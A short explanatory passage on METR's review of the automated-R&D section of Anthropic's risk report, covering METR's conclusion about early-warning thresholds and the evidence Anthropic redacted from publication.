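METR has had extensive access to Anthropic's unpublished data. In its November 2026 *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had in mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

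Readers cannot fully check that judgement. In a companion report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR states that to avoid helping competitors, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Even people who saw that evidence could interpret much of it in several ways. METR kept the right to say whether its findings depended on redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.
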